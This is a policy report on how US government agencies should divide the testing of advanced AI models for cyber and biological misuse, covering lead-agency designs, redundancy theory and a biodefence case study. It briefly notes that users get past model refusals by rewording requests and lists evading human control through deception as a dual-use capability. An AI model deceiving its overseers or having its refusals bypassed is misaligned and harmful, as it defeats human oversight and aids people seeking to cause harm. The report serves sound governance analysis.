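# One lead agency or many: who in government should evaluate dual-use AI capabilities

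## What is being evaluated, and what would it mean for one agency to lead?

Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, often before public release, to learn whether the models could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The testing requires people who understand AI, people who understand weapons and cyberattacks, and officials with the authority to respond to a bad result. These people usually work in different departments, so governments have to choose whether to make one agency responsible for the testing or divide the responsibility among several.

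### Dual-use capabilities and the tests for them

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that helps both legitimate users and people who intend serious harm. The usual cyber example is finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers use to get into a system. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can repair it, but a criminal who finds the same flaw can exploit it. Inside Privacy's law-firm summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, notes that this makes harmful uses hard to restrict without slowing defenders. In biology, a model that helps a student work out why an experiment failed could give the same help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. In a 2024 report to the president, the Department of Homeland Security found that public models help scientists design molecules and also lower the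 barrier for people planning chemical or biological attacks, according to Axios's *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), kept the order's three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated vulnerability discovery, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards that make it refuse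 dangerous requests, because users can often get around those refusals by rewording their requests.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Evaluators often reduce or remove the model's safeguards to measure its underlying skill. For cyber, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave the example of a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model runs its own code on one machine and tries to break into another. For biology, it described an uplift study, in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help and evaluators measure whether the procedure worked. The important measure in both cases is marginal risk, or how much the model adds to what a search engine or an older model already offered. Since laboratory studies cost far more than automated question sets, the Institute advised developers to start with cheap tests that could show a model lacks a dangerous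 skill, and to pay for expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear.

None of these tests measures danger directly. Someone who wants to use a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and a way to spread it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that a biological design from an AI model remains a prediction until somebody synthesises it and checks whether it works. Somebody therefore has to judge what a test score implies before it can inform policy.

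### Why governments test models that developers have already tested

Developers know their own models best, and the large companies already test for these dangers. But they often lack secret information, such as how a weapon works or what a hostile intelligence service can already do without AI. A company may have neither the specialists nor the clearances to write a realistic test based on that information. Government staff can do that work in classified settings.

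Independence is another reason, because an outside tester, unlike the developer, doesn't lose money when a release is delayed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that private outside testers often receive limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Government testers can sometimes get better terms. NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, described agreements that allow testing before release and in classified environments, frequently on models with weakened safeguards. There is some evidence that government testing is useful. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities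 that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found, though a well-equipped private tester might have found them too.

Governments can also act on a result in ways that nobody else can. A developer can hold back its own model, but it cannot prosecute an intruder, restrict exports or order a government department to patch its servers.

Some people doubt that the benefit of testing justifies the delay. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment whoever runs it, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive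 data. Testing is one way to get evidence sooner, but the government can test only the models it has access to, and American testing is voluntary.

### The American bodies

The United States has more agencies with a claim to this work than any newcomer would expect.

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which leads unclassified evaluations and serves as industry's main contact.
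- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them.
- The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile.
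- The Department of Homeland Security is CISA's parent and also works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- The Department of Health and Human Services contributes biomedical expertise, chiefly through the National Institutes of Health.
- The Treasury, a newcomer to AI, runs a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and shares in building the government's classified cyber test.
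- In the White House, the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council staff steer the agencies.

CAISI opened as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and now appears on its own web page as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" here covers all three periods. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group began in November 2024 with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

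The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its job is to coordinate the federal effort, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

Some of these are technical agencies, meaning government bodies or government-sponsored laboratories whose main asset is scientific or engineering expertise. CAISI and the national laboratories clearly qualify, while the Treasury does not. The NSA is harder to classify because it combines deep technical skill with an intelligence mission.

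### The seven tasks

"Evaluation" sounds like a single job. In government it breaks into seven, and each calls for a different kind of competence.

1. Getting access. Somebody has to persuade the developer to hand over the model, with enough information and time to test it properly. Charnock and colleagues argue that fuller access reduces false negatives, the cases in which a test misses a dangerous ability.
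2. Describing the threat. Somebody has to set out who might misuse the model, for which tasks, by what route and with what harm. A criminal gang and a hostile state would use automated vulnerability discovery differently, so one capability can need several descriptions.
3. Building tests. Specialists turn the threat into tasks that a model can attempt and a grader can score. They also have to keep those tasks out of the model's training data, or the model may simply have seen the answers.
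4. Running tests. Engineers supply tools, adjust instructions and sometimes train the model further to draw out its best performance. A half-hearted attempt makes a dangerous model look safe.
5. Judging the result. An official compares the score with a threshold and decides which side of the line the model falls on.
6. Acting. The government may ask for stronger safeguards, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, restrict exports or do nothing.
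7. Publishing or sharing. Findings may go to the public, to the developer, to allied governments or only to people with clearances.

A different agency can lead at each step. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 and which covers only cyber capabilities, is the clearest example. According to its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the classified test together and consult NIST. The Director of the NSA then decides, after consulting others, whether a model is a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold. The order creates no licensing power for the sixth task. The law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) noted that the decision belongs to a security official rather than a civilian standards body, and expected the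 process to run as a classified intelligence function.

An agency can also test models without deciding how the government responds or publishing the results. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department blocked both in 2026, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. That June, White House officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports, while it continued to evaluate models internally.

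Two readings of the order differ on who leads work on the classified benchmark. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's tasks with the lead agency first, and for this benchmark that agency is the NSA. Horizon Launchpad's guide *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the Treasury as a co-lead. The order gives the three agencies building the benchmark a joint instruction and doesn't rank them, so both readings are defensible.

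### Five ways to arrange the work

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is good at finding software flaws and also gives useful advice to beginners in a virology laboratory. A government could organise its response in five ways.

One agency could do everything. It would negotiate access, employ its own cyber specialists and virologists, set the thresholds, act on the results and decide what to publish. The developer would deal with a single office, but that office would need staff, secure facilities and legal powers that other departments already have.

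One agency could also lead while others contribute. A lead agency is the one body answerable for a job across government, whether or not others take part. It might borrow virologists from a health agency and intrusion experts from an intelligence agency, but it would sign the final assessment and be responsible for any mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the lead can require other agencies to help. If it can only ask, it will get experts only when their own agencies can spare them.

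Under a third arrangement, each kind of risk has its own lead agency, or domain lead. The NSA might judge the model's cyber skills and a health agency its biology skills, so each judgement would come from people who know the subject. The arrangement is weakest when a model's skills combine across domains. If a model could help an intruder take over automated laboratory equipment, for instance, each domain lead could reasonably think the case belonged to the other.

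A government that does not want to move authority can appoint a coordinator, which convenes agencies and passes information between them but cannot decide for them. CAISI is the coordinator in the TRAINS Taskforce, although it acts as a lead agency when it runs unclassified tests. A coordinator is easy to set up and does not threaten any agency's authority. But if two agencies disagree about the virology result, it can only bring them back to discuss it and cannot settle the dispute.

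Finally, several agencies could test the same capability independently and compare their answers. Disagreement would signal a possible error before anyone relied on the result. The drawbacks are duplicated work and greater exposure, since each additional tester means another team handling a model with its safeguards off.

Distributed responsibility is the broader term for any arrangement in which several agencies are each responsible for part of the job and none is answerable for the whole. It includes domain leads with nobody above them, and independent agencies with a coordinator. A government can also use different designs for different tasks among the seven. For example, one office could negotiate access, two laboratories could run the tests separately, and one official could judge the results.

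### Accountability and speed against expertise and resilience

People who favour a single lead agency usually begin with accountability. If a model that passed the government's tests later helps someone shut down a hospital network, legislators can summon one director and ask what went wrong. When several agencies share responsibility, each can truthfully answer that it did its own part. Supporters also argue that a single lead would save time. Executive Order 14409 envisages access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, and every agency that wants its own briefing and tests uses up some of that time.

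Much of the industry wants CAISI to lead. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called it the "right institutional home" for this work. That endorsement deserves slightly less weight because companies have an obvious reason to like a tester that cannot order them to do anything. Outside industry, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argued on public-interest grounds for an agency dedicated to evaluating the latest models.

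The NSA also has supporters, and its deputy director wants access to all models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A CNN report that KQ2 ran in August 2026 described some officials who would route testing through the NSA and others who thought its secrecy rules would complicate the work. Both groups can accept that some agency should lead.

One argument against a single lead agency is that few experts in cyber intrusions also know why a virus culture fails, and an agency that tries to hire for every field has to compete with departments that have spent decades building such teams. A single agency's blind spots could also become the whole government's. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's Director both sets the cyber standard and judges models against it,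 which leaves no outside party with the technical skill to catch an error.

An evaluator can fail for political or financial reasons as well as technical ones. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, described CAISI as having $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent publications, and as having been asked to report informally to a White House office. A country that relied on CAISI alone would be exposed to all of these problems. Supporters of a single lead can reply that CAISI is fragile because it lacks money and legal authority, and that dividing the work among six agencies with the same shortages would produce six fragile testers. This reply is stronger on the weakness of agencies than on political pressure, which a well-funded agency can also face.

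Extra agencies give more protection if they would fail in different ways. Evaluators that share data, methods or assumptions can make the same mistake, which is called a correlated error. For example, two agencies that run the same question set with the same restricted access to the model will probably miss the same thing, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

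## What does theory predict about one evaluator and about several?

Scholars were arguing about duplicate agencies long before governments tested AI models. Those who favour several agencies mostly reason from engineering, where a spare part covers for a broken one. Their critics reply that agencies, unlike spare parts, know about each other, so they may copy each other's mistakes or leave the work to someone else.

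### Why a second agency might catch what the first one missed

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with a pilot who had rudder trouble but landed safely using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are highly redundant. He also argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces.

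When a test misses a dangerous ability, the result looks the same as it would for a harmless model. An agency working alone may not learn of its mistake until someone misuses the model, but a second test can reveal it earlier.

Jonathan Bendor's 1985 book *Parallel Systems* illustrates the idea with a numerical example, which the website Farnam Street quotes. A car has two brake circuits, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and a third circuit cuts that to one in a thousand. Two circuits that share a leaking fluid reservoir would give the driver far less protection, because their failures would not be independent.

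Government agencies' errors are sometimes nearly independent. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, imagine that the federal regulator of offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards. A Coast Guard inspection of the same rig could still find the problem. The Coast Guard would be checking against international standards, so it would probably not repeat the regulator's mistake.

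Intelligence agencies are a closer comparison for AI evaluators, since both judge uncertain threats and do much of that work in secret. After September 11, 2001, reformers wanted to centralise American intelligence. O'Connell (2006), in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence*, warned that unifying agencies can destroy safeguards and end useful competition, both among the agencies and among the congressional committees that oversee them. She also suggested that several agencies are harder to capture than one, because an industry has to win over each of them to get its way.

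Still, few governments divide work to catch errors. Freeman and Rossi describe a bargaining model in which lawmakers who disagree give a task to two agencies because they expect the result to fall between what each agency would do alone. Committee members also want a share of the task for the agencies they oversee. So the fact that five departments have a role in AI testing is no evidence that anyone designed them to check one another or considered whether they would make different mistakes.

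### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluator can err by clearing a dangerous model or by raising an alarm over a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied organisations whose members make both kinds of error, approving some bad projects and rejecting some good ones. They compared a "polyarchy", where any decision maker can approve a project alone, with a "hierarchy", where several people must each approve it. The polyarchy approves more good projects and more bad ones than the hierarchy does.

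Suppose two evaluators each independently clear a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. If clearance from either is enough for release, a safe model gets through with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and a dangerous one with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If both must clear the model, the probabilities are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.3² = 0.09. Which arrangement is better depends on how bad each error is. Larry Heimann applied this kind of reasoning to NASA in a 1993 article on the Challenger disaster, since the agency had to avoid both launching an unsafe shuttle and grounding a safe one.

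A larger example, with invented numbers, shows how much the outcome depends on the rule for combining results. Three evaluators test every model. Each catches a real danger with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm over a safe model with probability 0.1. We assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the government acts on a single flag, a danger escapes only when all three evaluators miss it. The probability of that is 0.3³ = 0.027, so the detection rate is 0.973. A safe model avoids a false alarm only if all three clear it, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the false alarm rate is 0.271.

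If the government acts only on a majority, at least two of the three evaluators have to flag the model. If the model is dangerous, exactly two flag it with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 and all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, for a total of 0.784. If the model is safe, the total is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If all three must agree before the government acts, they catch a danger with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

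The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 100 invented models, of which ten are dangerous.

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous models caught, of 10 | Safe models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 0.700 | 0.100 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Any one of three flags | 0.973 | 0.271 | 9.7 | 24.4 |
| Majority of three | 0.784 | 0.028 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| All three agree | 0.343 | 0.001 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

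The majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single evaluator but requires three times as much testing. The "any flag" rule catches nearly everything, but about seven in ten of its alarms are false. That many false alarms may be fine if an alarm leads only to another week of tests, but would be hard to defend if every alarm blocked a release. A government could use both rules, retesting after one flag and asking for stronger safeguards after two.

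The bottom row shows a serious weakness of evaluation by consensus, since three agencies that act only when all of them agree catch half as many dangers as one agency would alone. A coordinator that cannot overrule its members could easily end up with this rule without choosing it. Someone therefore still has to decide how the results from several testers count, so much of the evidence for redundancy is compatible with a single lead agency.

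### When evaluators fail together

So far we have assumed that the evaluators' misses are independent. Now suppose that all three use the same question set, and that there is a 0.15 probability that the set cannot detect a given danger. Each evaluator's overall miss rate stays at 0.3, so examining the agencies one at a time would not reveal the change.

In the other 85% of cases, suppose each evaluator misses with probability m, independently of the others. Each evaluator's overall miss rate is 0.3, so 0.15 + 0.85m = 0.3, which gives m = 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.176. The probability that all three miss in these cases is 0.176³, or about 0.0055. Including the shared blind spot, the overall probability that all three miss is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0055, or about 0.155. The "any flag" catch rate falls from 0.973 to about 0.845.

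Adding more evaluators of the same kind barely helps. With this blind spot, two catch about 0.824, three catch about 0.845, and no number of them can exceed 0.85. Two fully independent evaluators would catch 0.91. So a government with money for a third team might do better to spend it on making the second team different from the first, with its own tests, its own account of how an attacker would behave and, if possible, a different kind of access to the model. The blind spot lowers the majority rule's figure only from 0.784 to 0.780, because a catch by just one of the three evaluators never counted under that rule.

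In his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan warned that extra protection can increase the risks it is meant to reduce. He was considering proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He gave three reasons. Under "common-mode error", one fault defeats several protections at once. For instance, a new guard working for thieves could help them past all the other guards. "Social shirking" happens when guards relax because others are watching. "Overcompensation" happens when people who feel safer take bigger risks.

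The evidence for these effects is weaker than the theoretical argument for them. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism works under stated assumptions, but not how often real guards behave that way. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested further ways in which extra guards could do harm, and cited interviews with guard forces as some evidence that these occur at commercial plants. But he noted that such arguments show only that staffing needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, of little relevance to protecting nuclear sites.

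In AI evaluation, the insider threat Sagan describes is mainly a risk of leaks, which grows with every extra team. But a bad test at one agency does not usually spoil a good test at another. Extra evaluators seem more likely to make assessments worse through overcompensation. A developer might cut its own testing because three agencies will look at the model, or an agency might clear a borderline case because it expects someone else to catch any problem.

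### Agencies that leave the work to others

Unlike the brakes in Bendor's example, agencies decide how hard to work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built this into a game-theoretic model. A political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies, whose policy preferences may differ from the principal's, choose their own policies or levels of effort.

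Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose agencies don't share its aims. It helps less when even one agency does share them. In that case several agencies can do worse than one, because each would like the others to do the work. *Redundancy and Reliability* similarly concludes that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable.

In the invented example, a lone evaluator catches 0.7 of dangers. If there are three evaluators and the government acts on any one flag, each could slacken until it caught only about 0.33 of dangers before the group did no better than the lone evaluator, since 1 − 0.67³ is about 0.70. Under the majority rule, the group loses its advantage once each evaluator's rate falls to about 0.64. Free-riding is therefore a serious threat under the majority rule but a modest one when any single flag is enough.

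Weak effort is also hard to detect from outside, because a half-hearted test of a dangerous model and a thorough test of a harmless one can give the same result. One partial check would be to give each agency a model with a known dangerous skill and see which agencies find it. Making one named agency answerable for each test would also help, though it would lose some of the protection that duplication provides.

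Agencies may also decline a job altogether. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, found mixed evidence for the usual assumption among critics of bureaucracy that agencies try to expand their authority, and gave examples of agencies "under-reaching". The Environmental Protection Agency told the Supreme Court that it could not regulate greenhouse gases. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco, then claimed that it could. Gersen suggested that agencies may value autonomy more than wider authority, and may avoid areas that are controversial or bring them into conflict with other agencies.

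Agencies have plenty of reasons to use less authority over AI evaluation than they have. An agency will be blamed if it clears a dangerous model but will get little credit for clearing harmless ones. If a model's capabilities fall between two agencies' remits, each agency can save itself trouble by reading its own remit narrowly. Gersen's earlier article, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, covers such gaps alongside the more familiar problem of two agencies with the same power.

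Overlap between agencies can protect against gaps in oversight and stop firms from picking the most lenient regulator. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argued that when Congress reformed American bank regulation, it failed to consider creating more overlap, which might have prevented financial institutions from choosing to answer only to the weakest regulator. Developers could do the same in voluntary AI testing when they can choose which agency evaluates their models.

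### Agencies with more than one goal

Reformers also have to decide which goals belong together in one agency. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, described a basic choice between lumping decisions on different issues together and splitting them up. Lumping lets one director weigh the goals against each other, but the goals are rarely equally easy to measure.

Suppose an agency writes AI standards and also tests models for dangerous skills. Its superiors can count the standards it publishes and the companies that adopt them, but not the attacks its tests prevent. The director moves five people from testing to standards. The agency publishes two more documents that year, and its chance of catching a dangerous model drops from 0.7 to 0.6. The documents appear in the annual report, but the lower catch rate may stay hidden for years, until a dangerous model gets through. If her budget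 depends on visible results, the director will be tempted to move more people the next year, even if she cares about both goals.

Goals can also conflict outright. An agency that promotes an industry works against that goal when it delays one of the industry's products. This conflict was one reason Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Similarly, an intelligence agency may want to keep a newly found software flaw secret and use it, while an agency that defends networks wants the flaw repaired.

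Splitting the goals between agencies makes each agency easier to judge. But a body whose only job is to find dangers will tend to flag too much, because it suffers for every miss and hardly at all for a false alarm. Disagreements that one director used to settle also have to be settled by someone above both agencies. In a 2009 article on land management, Eric Biber proposed a middle course, arguing that a competing agency can monitor one that has several goals. For AI, that could mean leaving tests with a body that has other duties while a second agency checks a sample of the tests.

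### What coordination can repair

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies fixes gaps and turf disputes. The Department of Homeland Security took in parts of more than forty agencies after 2001, and disputes over jurisdiction persisted, including in drug enforcement, where auditors saw a risk to officers' safety. They argue that a merger often turns a conflict between agencies into a conflict inside one. In a single AI evaluator, cyber specialists and biologists would still compete for money, but a director could settle the dispute. Freeman and Rossi give that advantage less attention than it deserves.

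They distinguish four ways in which agencies share a field, and the problems differ:

- Two agencies may do the same job, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust, and have to avoid duplicating or contradicting each other.
- Each may cover its own part of a larger system. In food safety, where some fifteen agencies have a role, the danger is inconsistent oversight and gaps.
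- Agencies with different missions may have to cooperate on one task, such as policing a border that runs through protected land.
- Every agency may have to approve a decision, which gives each of them a veto.

All four could arise in AI evaluation. Two laboratories might run the same cyber test, domain leads might divide the risks, and an intelligence agency might need help from a standards body with quite different aims. If the government could act only with every department's consent, it would be using the "all three agree" rule, which has a catch rate of 0.343.

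Freeman and Rossi's mildest remedy is consultation, which varies in strength. A law may merely permit an agency to consult others, or it may require consultation. A stronger version requires the agency to respond publicly. For example, before the Environmental Protection Agency issues certain pesticide rules, it must seek comments from two other departments and publish its response to any that arrive within thirty days. In hydropower licensing, the energy regulator can reject another agency's recommendation only if it finds that the recommendation conflicts with the law. The strongest form requires the other agency's consent.

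Consultation keeps responsibility in one place, so it suits cases where one agency should decide but lacks some of the expertise. For example, it would suit a lead evaluator that needs advice from virologists. Agencies can easily treat weaker forms of consultation as a formality, and they often receive advice after they have made up their minds. Executive Order 14409 requires the Director of the NSA to consult, but how much this restrains him depends on whether he has to respond to the advice he receives.

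Agencies can also sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that divides tasks or sets terms for sharing information. These agreements are quick and flexible, but courts generally cannot enforce them. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. The next year nine agencies signed a memorandum that put the department in the lead but left the decisions with the other agencies, and applicants still had to go from agency to agency. In 2009, with White House involvement, the nine signed a new memorandum that set deadlines and gave the lead to the agencies that managed the land or regulated the lines.

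Joint rulemaking, in which two agencies write binding rules together, takes more effort and lasts longer. Freeman and Rossi think it works best when companies need consistent rules and the agencies expect to gain from pooling their expertise. Joint rulemaking could produce a common testing standard if the law required companies to meet one. None of these tools works well when agencies are in serious conflict. Freeman and Rossi conclude that someone at the centre, usually the White House, then has to intervene.

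The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives more practical advice. Its eight leading practices for interagency collaboration are to define common outcomes, ensure accountability, bridge the agencies' different cultures, sustain leadership, clarify roles, include the relevant participants, pool resources and information, and keep written agreements up to date. Agencies often neglect these basic practices. Freeman and Rossi cite a GAO review of financial regulators which found that seven of nine had no written policy for coordinating their rules.

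Clear roles and written agreements can close gaps between agencies' remits, and pooled resources can spare one agency from building a laboratory that another already has. These measures do less to prevent free-riding, because an agreement can assign a test to an agency without showing how much effort the agency put into it. They also don't make it possible to count prevented attacks. Shah (2018) warned in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that coordination required by statute may also blur responsibility within the executive branch and weaken the president's control over it.

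Close cooperation can make correlated error worse. Agencies that agree early on a threat description, a set of test questions and a scoring method will get results that are easy to compare, but they will also share any blind spots in those choices. They can limit the damage by agreeing on what question to answer and how to report the answer, then building and running their tests separately. Each agency would record its judgement before seeing anyone else's.

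## What happened when responsibility for biodefence was spread across departments?

Biodefence is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous outbreaks, whether they start naturally, through a laboratory accident or through an attack. In the United States many departments share this work, and auditors have reviewed the arrangement repeatedly since 2009. Few other cases of distributed responsibility have such a long written record. Biodefence and AI evaluation also need a similar mix of people.

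### Two dozen officials and nobody in charge

In 2010 GAO interviewed officials from 12 federal departments about biosurveillance, the part of biodefence that watches for outbreaks, and called for a national strategy and someone to lead it. In a wider review of duplication in government in 2011, GAO counted more than two dozen presidential appointees with biodefence duties but found no person or agency responsible for overseeing all of the work. Currie (2016), a GAO director, repeated the finding to a Senate committee in *Biodefense*.

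In 2011, GAO suggested that the White House's Homeland Security Council consider creating a "focal point" for coordination. According to Currie, White House staff replied in December 2014 that two directorates of the National Security Council were doing that job together. He called this an important step, but as of February 2016 the government still had no strategy that ranked biological risks and matched spending to them.

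The number of appointees is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a country may reasonably want different officials to watch for disease in cattle and to run hospitals for veterans. The more serious complaint was that nobody could move money between departments or take on a task that all of them had left alone. For instance, officials from the border agency and the Geological Survey later told GAO that there was a significant gap in data on wildlife disease. Better data would help doctors, vets and wildlife biologists, but perhaps none of their departments would benefit enough to pay for it.

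GAO found that the main biodefence agencies shared threat information through many working groups and agreements. But in October 2017, it found no mechanism for using that information to set budget priorities across all of them. Agencies could therefore agree about a threat and still plan their spending separately.

### A centre that depended on other agencies' data

Congress had already tried to fix part of the problem in 2007, when it created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center inside the Department of Homeland Security to combine information about human, animal and plant health, food and the environment. A few dead birds and a few unexplained fevers might mean little separately, but an analyst who saw both could suspect an outbreak before specialists in animal or human health did.

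The centre's job was to coordinate, and it relied mainly on other agencies' information. The law asked member agencies to use their "best efforts" to share information, and to lend the centre staff and connect their data systems to it, but it didn't name any agency that had to join. An agency became a member by signing a memorandum of understanding, and then had to agree with the centre on how to connect their systems.

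Two years later, GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2009) found that the centre lacked the data it considered most critical, from the earliest stages of an outbreak. Only two of its 11 partner agencies had assigned staff to it. Its computer system mainly gathered public information from the internet, because the partners had not supplied the data it was meant to analyse. Many officials were unsure what the centre was for or what their agencies would gain from taking part.

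According to ASIS's *Biosurveillance Stays Stovepiped* (2010), a security-industry article on the audit, some agencies worried that the centre would publish their data before they did, or use it in intelligence reports that contradicted their own analysis. Some said that in a major crisis they would simply send critical data to the Homeland Security department's main operations centre.

GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) surveyed and interviewed 19 federal departments and agencies. Five shared raw data with the centre, and three had given it dedicated liaison staff. Disease monitoring was a major part of the mission at 11 of the 19, and eight of those 11 said the centre's products did little or nothing to help them identify outbreaks. They usually got the same information sooner from one another. Of the other eight agencies, which had smaller roles, five found the products moderately helpful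 for spotting events. The centre seems to have been most useful to people who had no analysts of their own.

A stronger leader could have fixed only some of this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held confidential commercial information that it could not legally pass on. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had agreements with the states that restricted sharing, and removing personal details took so long that the data were no longer useful. Other agencies could have shared more but did not trust the Department of Homeland Security, which had a law enforcement role, to present the data in context. Some data did not exist. Water utilities, for example, reported violations of drinking water standards every three months, far too slowly for an early warning. An order from the top might have overcome the mistrust, but removing the legal limits would have required new laws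 or agreements, and collecting the missing data would have required money.

Seven of the 19 officials, without being asked directly, questioned whether a federal centre could achieve early warning by combining data. Officials at one agency pointed out that no peer-reviewed study had confirmed that the method worked and that it had never detected a large-scale threat. They added that outbreaks appear locally first. GAO set out several options, including giving the centre more authority and moving its job to another agency, but recommended none of them. According to HSToday, GAO cautioned that a replacement might face the same problems.

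By the time of GAO's *Biodefense* (2023), the centre had a better reputation. It had access to aggregated medical data from the Department of Veterans Affairs, with identifying details removed, and it had helped the Interior Department improve a database of wildlife deaths. Several partners had found its reports particularly useful early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when little was known about the disease.

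| | 2009 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $8 million | $10–13 million in recent years | About $16 million |
| Partners that had lent staff | 2 of 11 agencies | 3 of 19 bodies | 3 departments |
| Access to data | Lacked the most critical early data | 5 of 19 bodies shared raw data | New veterans' and wildlife data, but no raw CDC data |
| Partners' opinion | 12 of 14 bodies were unsure of its value or purpose | 8 of 11 main bodies got little or no help in spotting outbreaks | 11 of 12 selected agencies used its products |

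The centre improved without becoming a lead agency. It had more money, and it had sought data that its partners could legally share. The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table, because GAO chose the 2023 interviewees partly for their familiarity with the centre. Getting people to use a daily email is also a much lower standard than detecting an outbreak early, and GAO still criticised the centre for having no clear measures of its performance.

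CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce also relies on borrowed expertise. But CAISI has its own agreements with developers, so it can offer its partners access to models they might not otherwise see. The biosurveillance centre mostly offered its largest partners information they already had.

### From the Vice President to the Health Secretary

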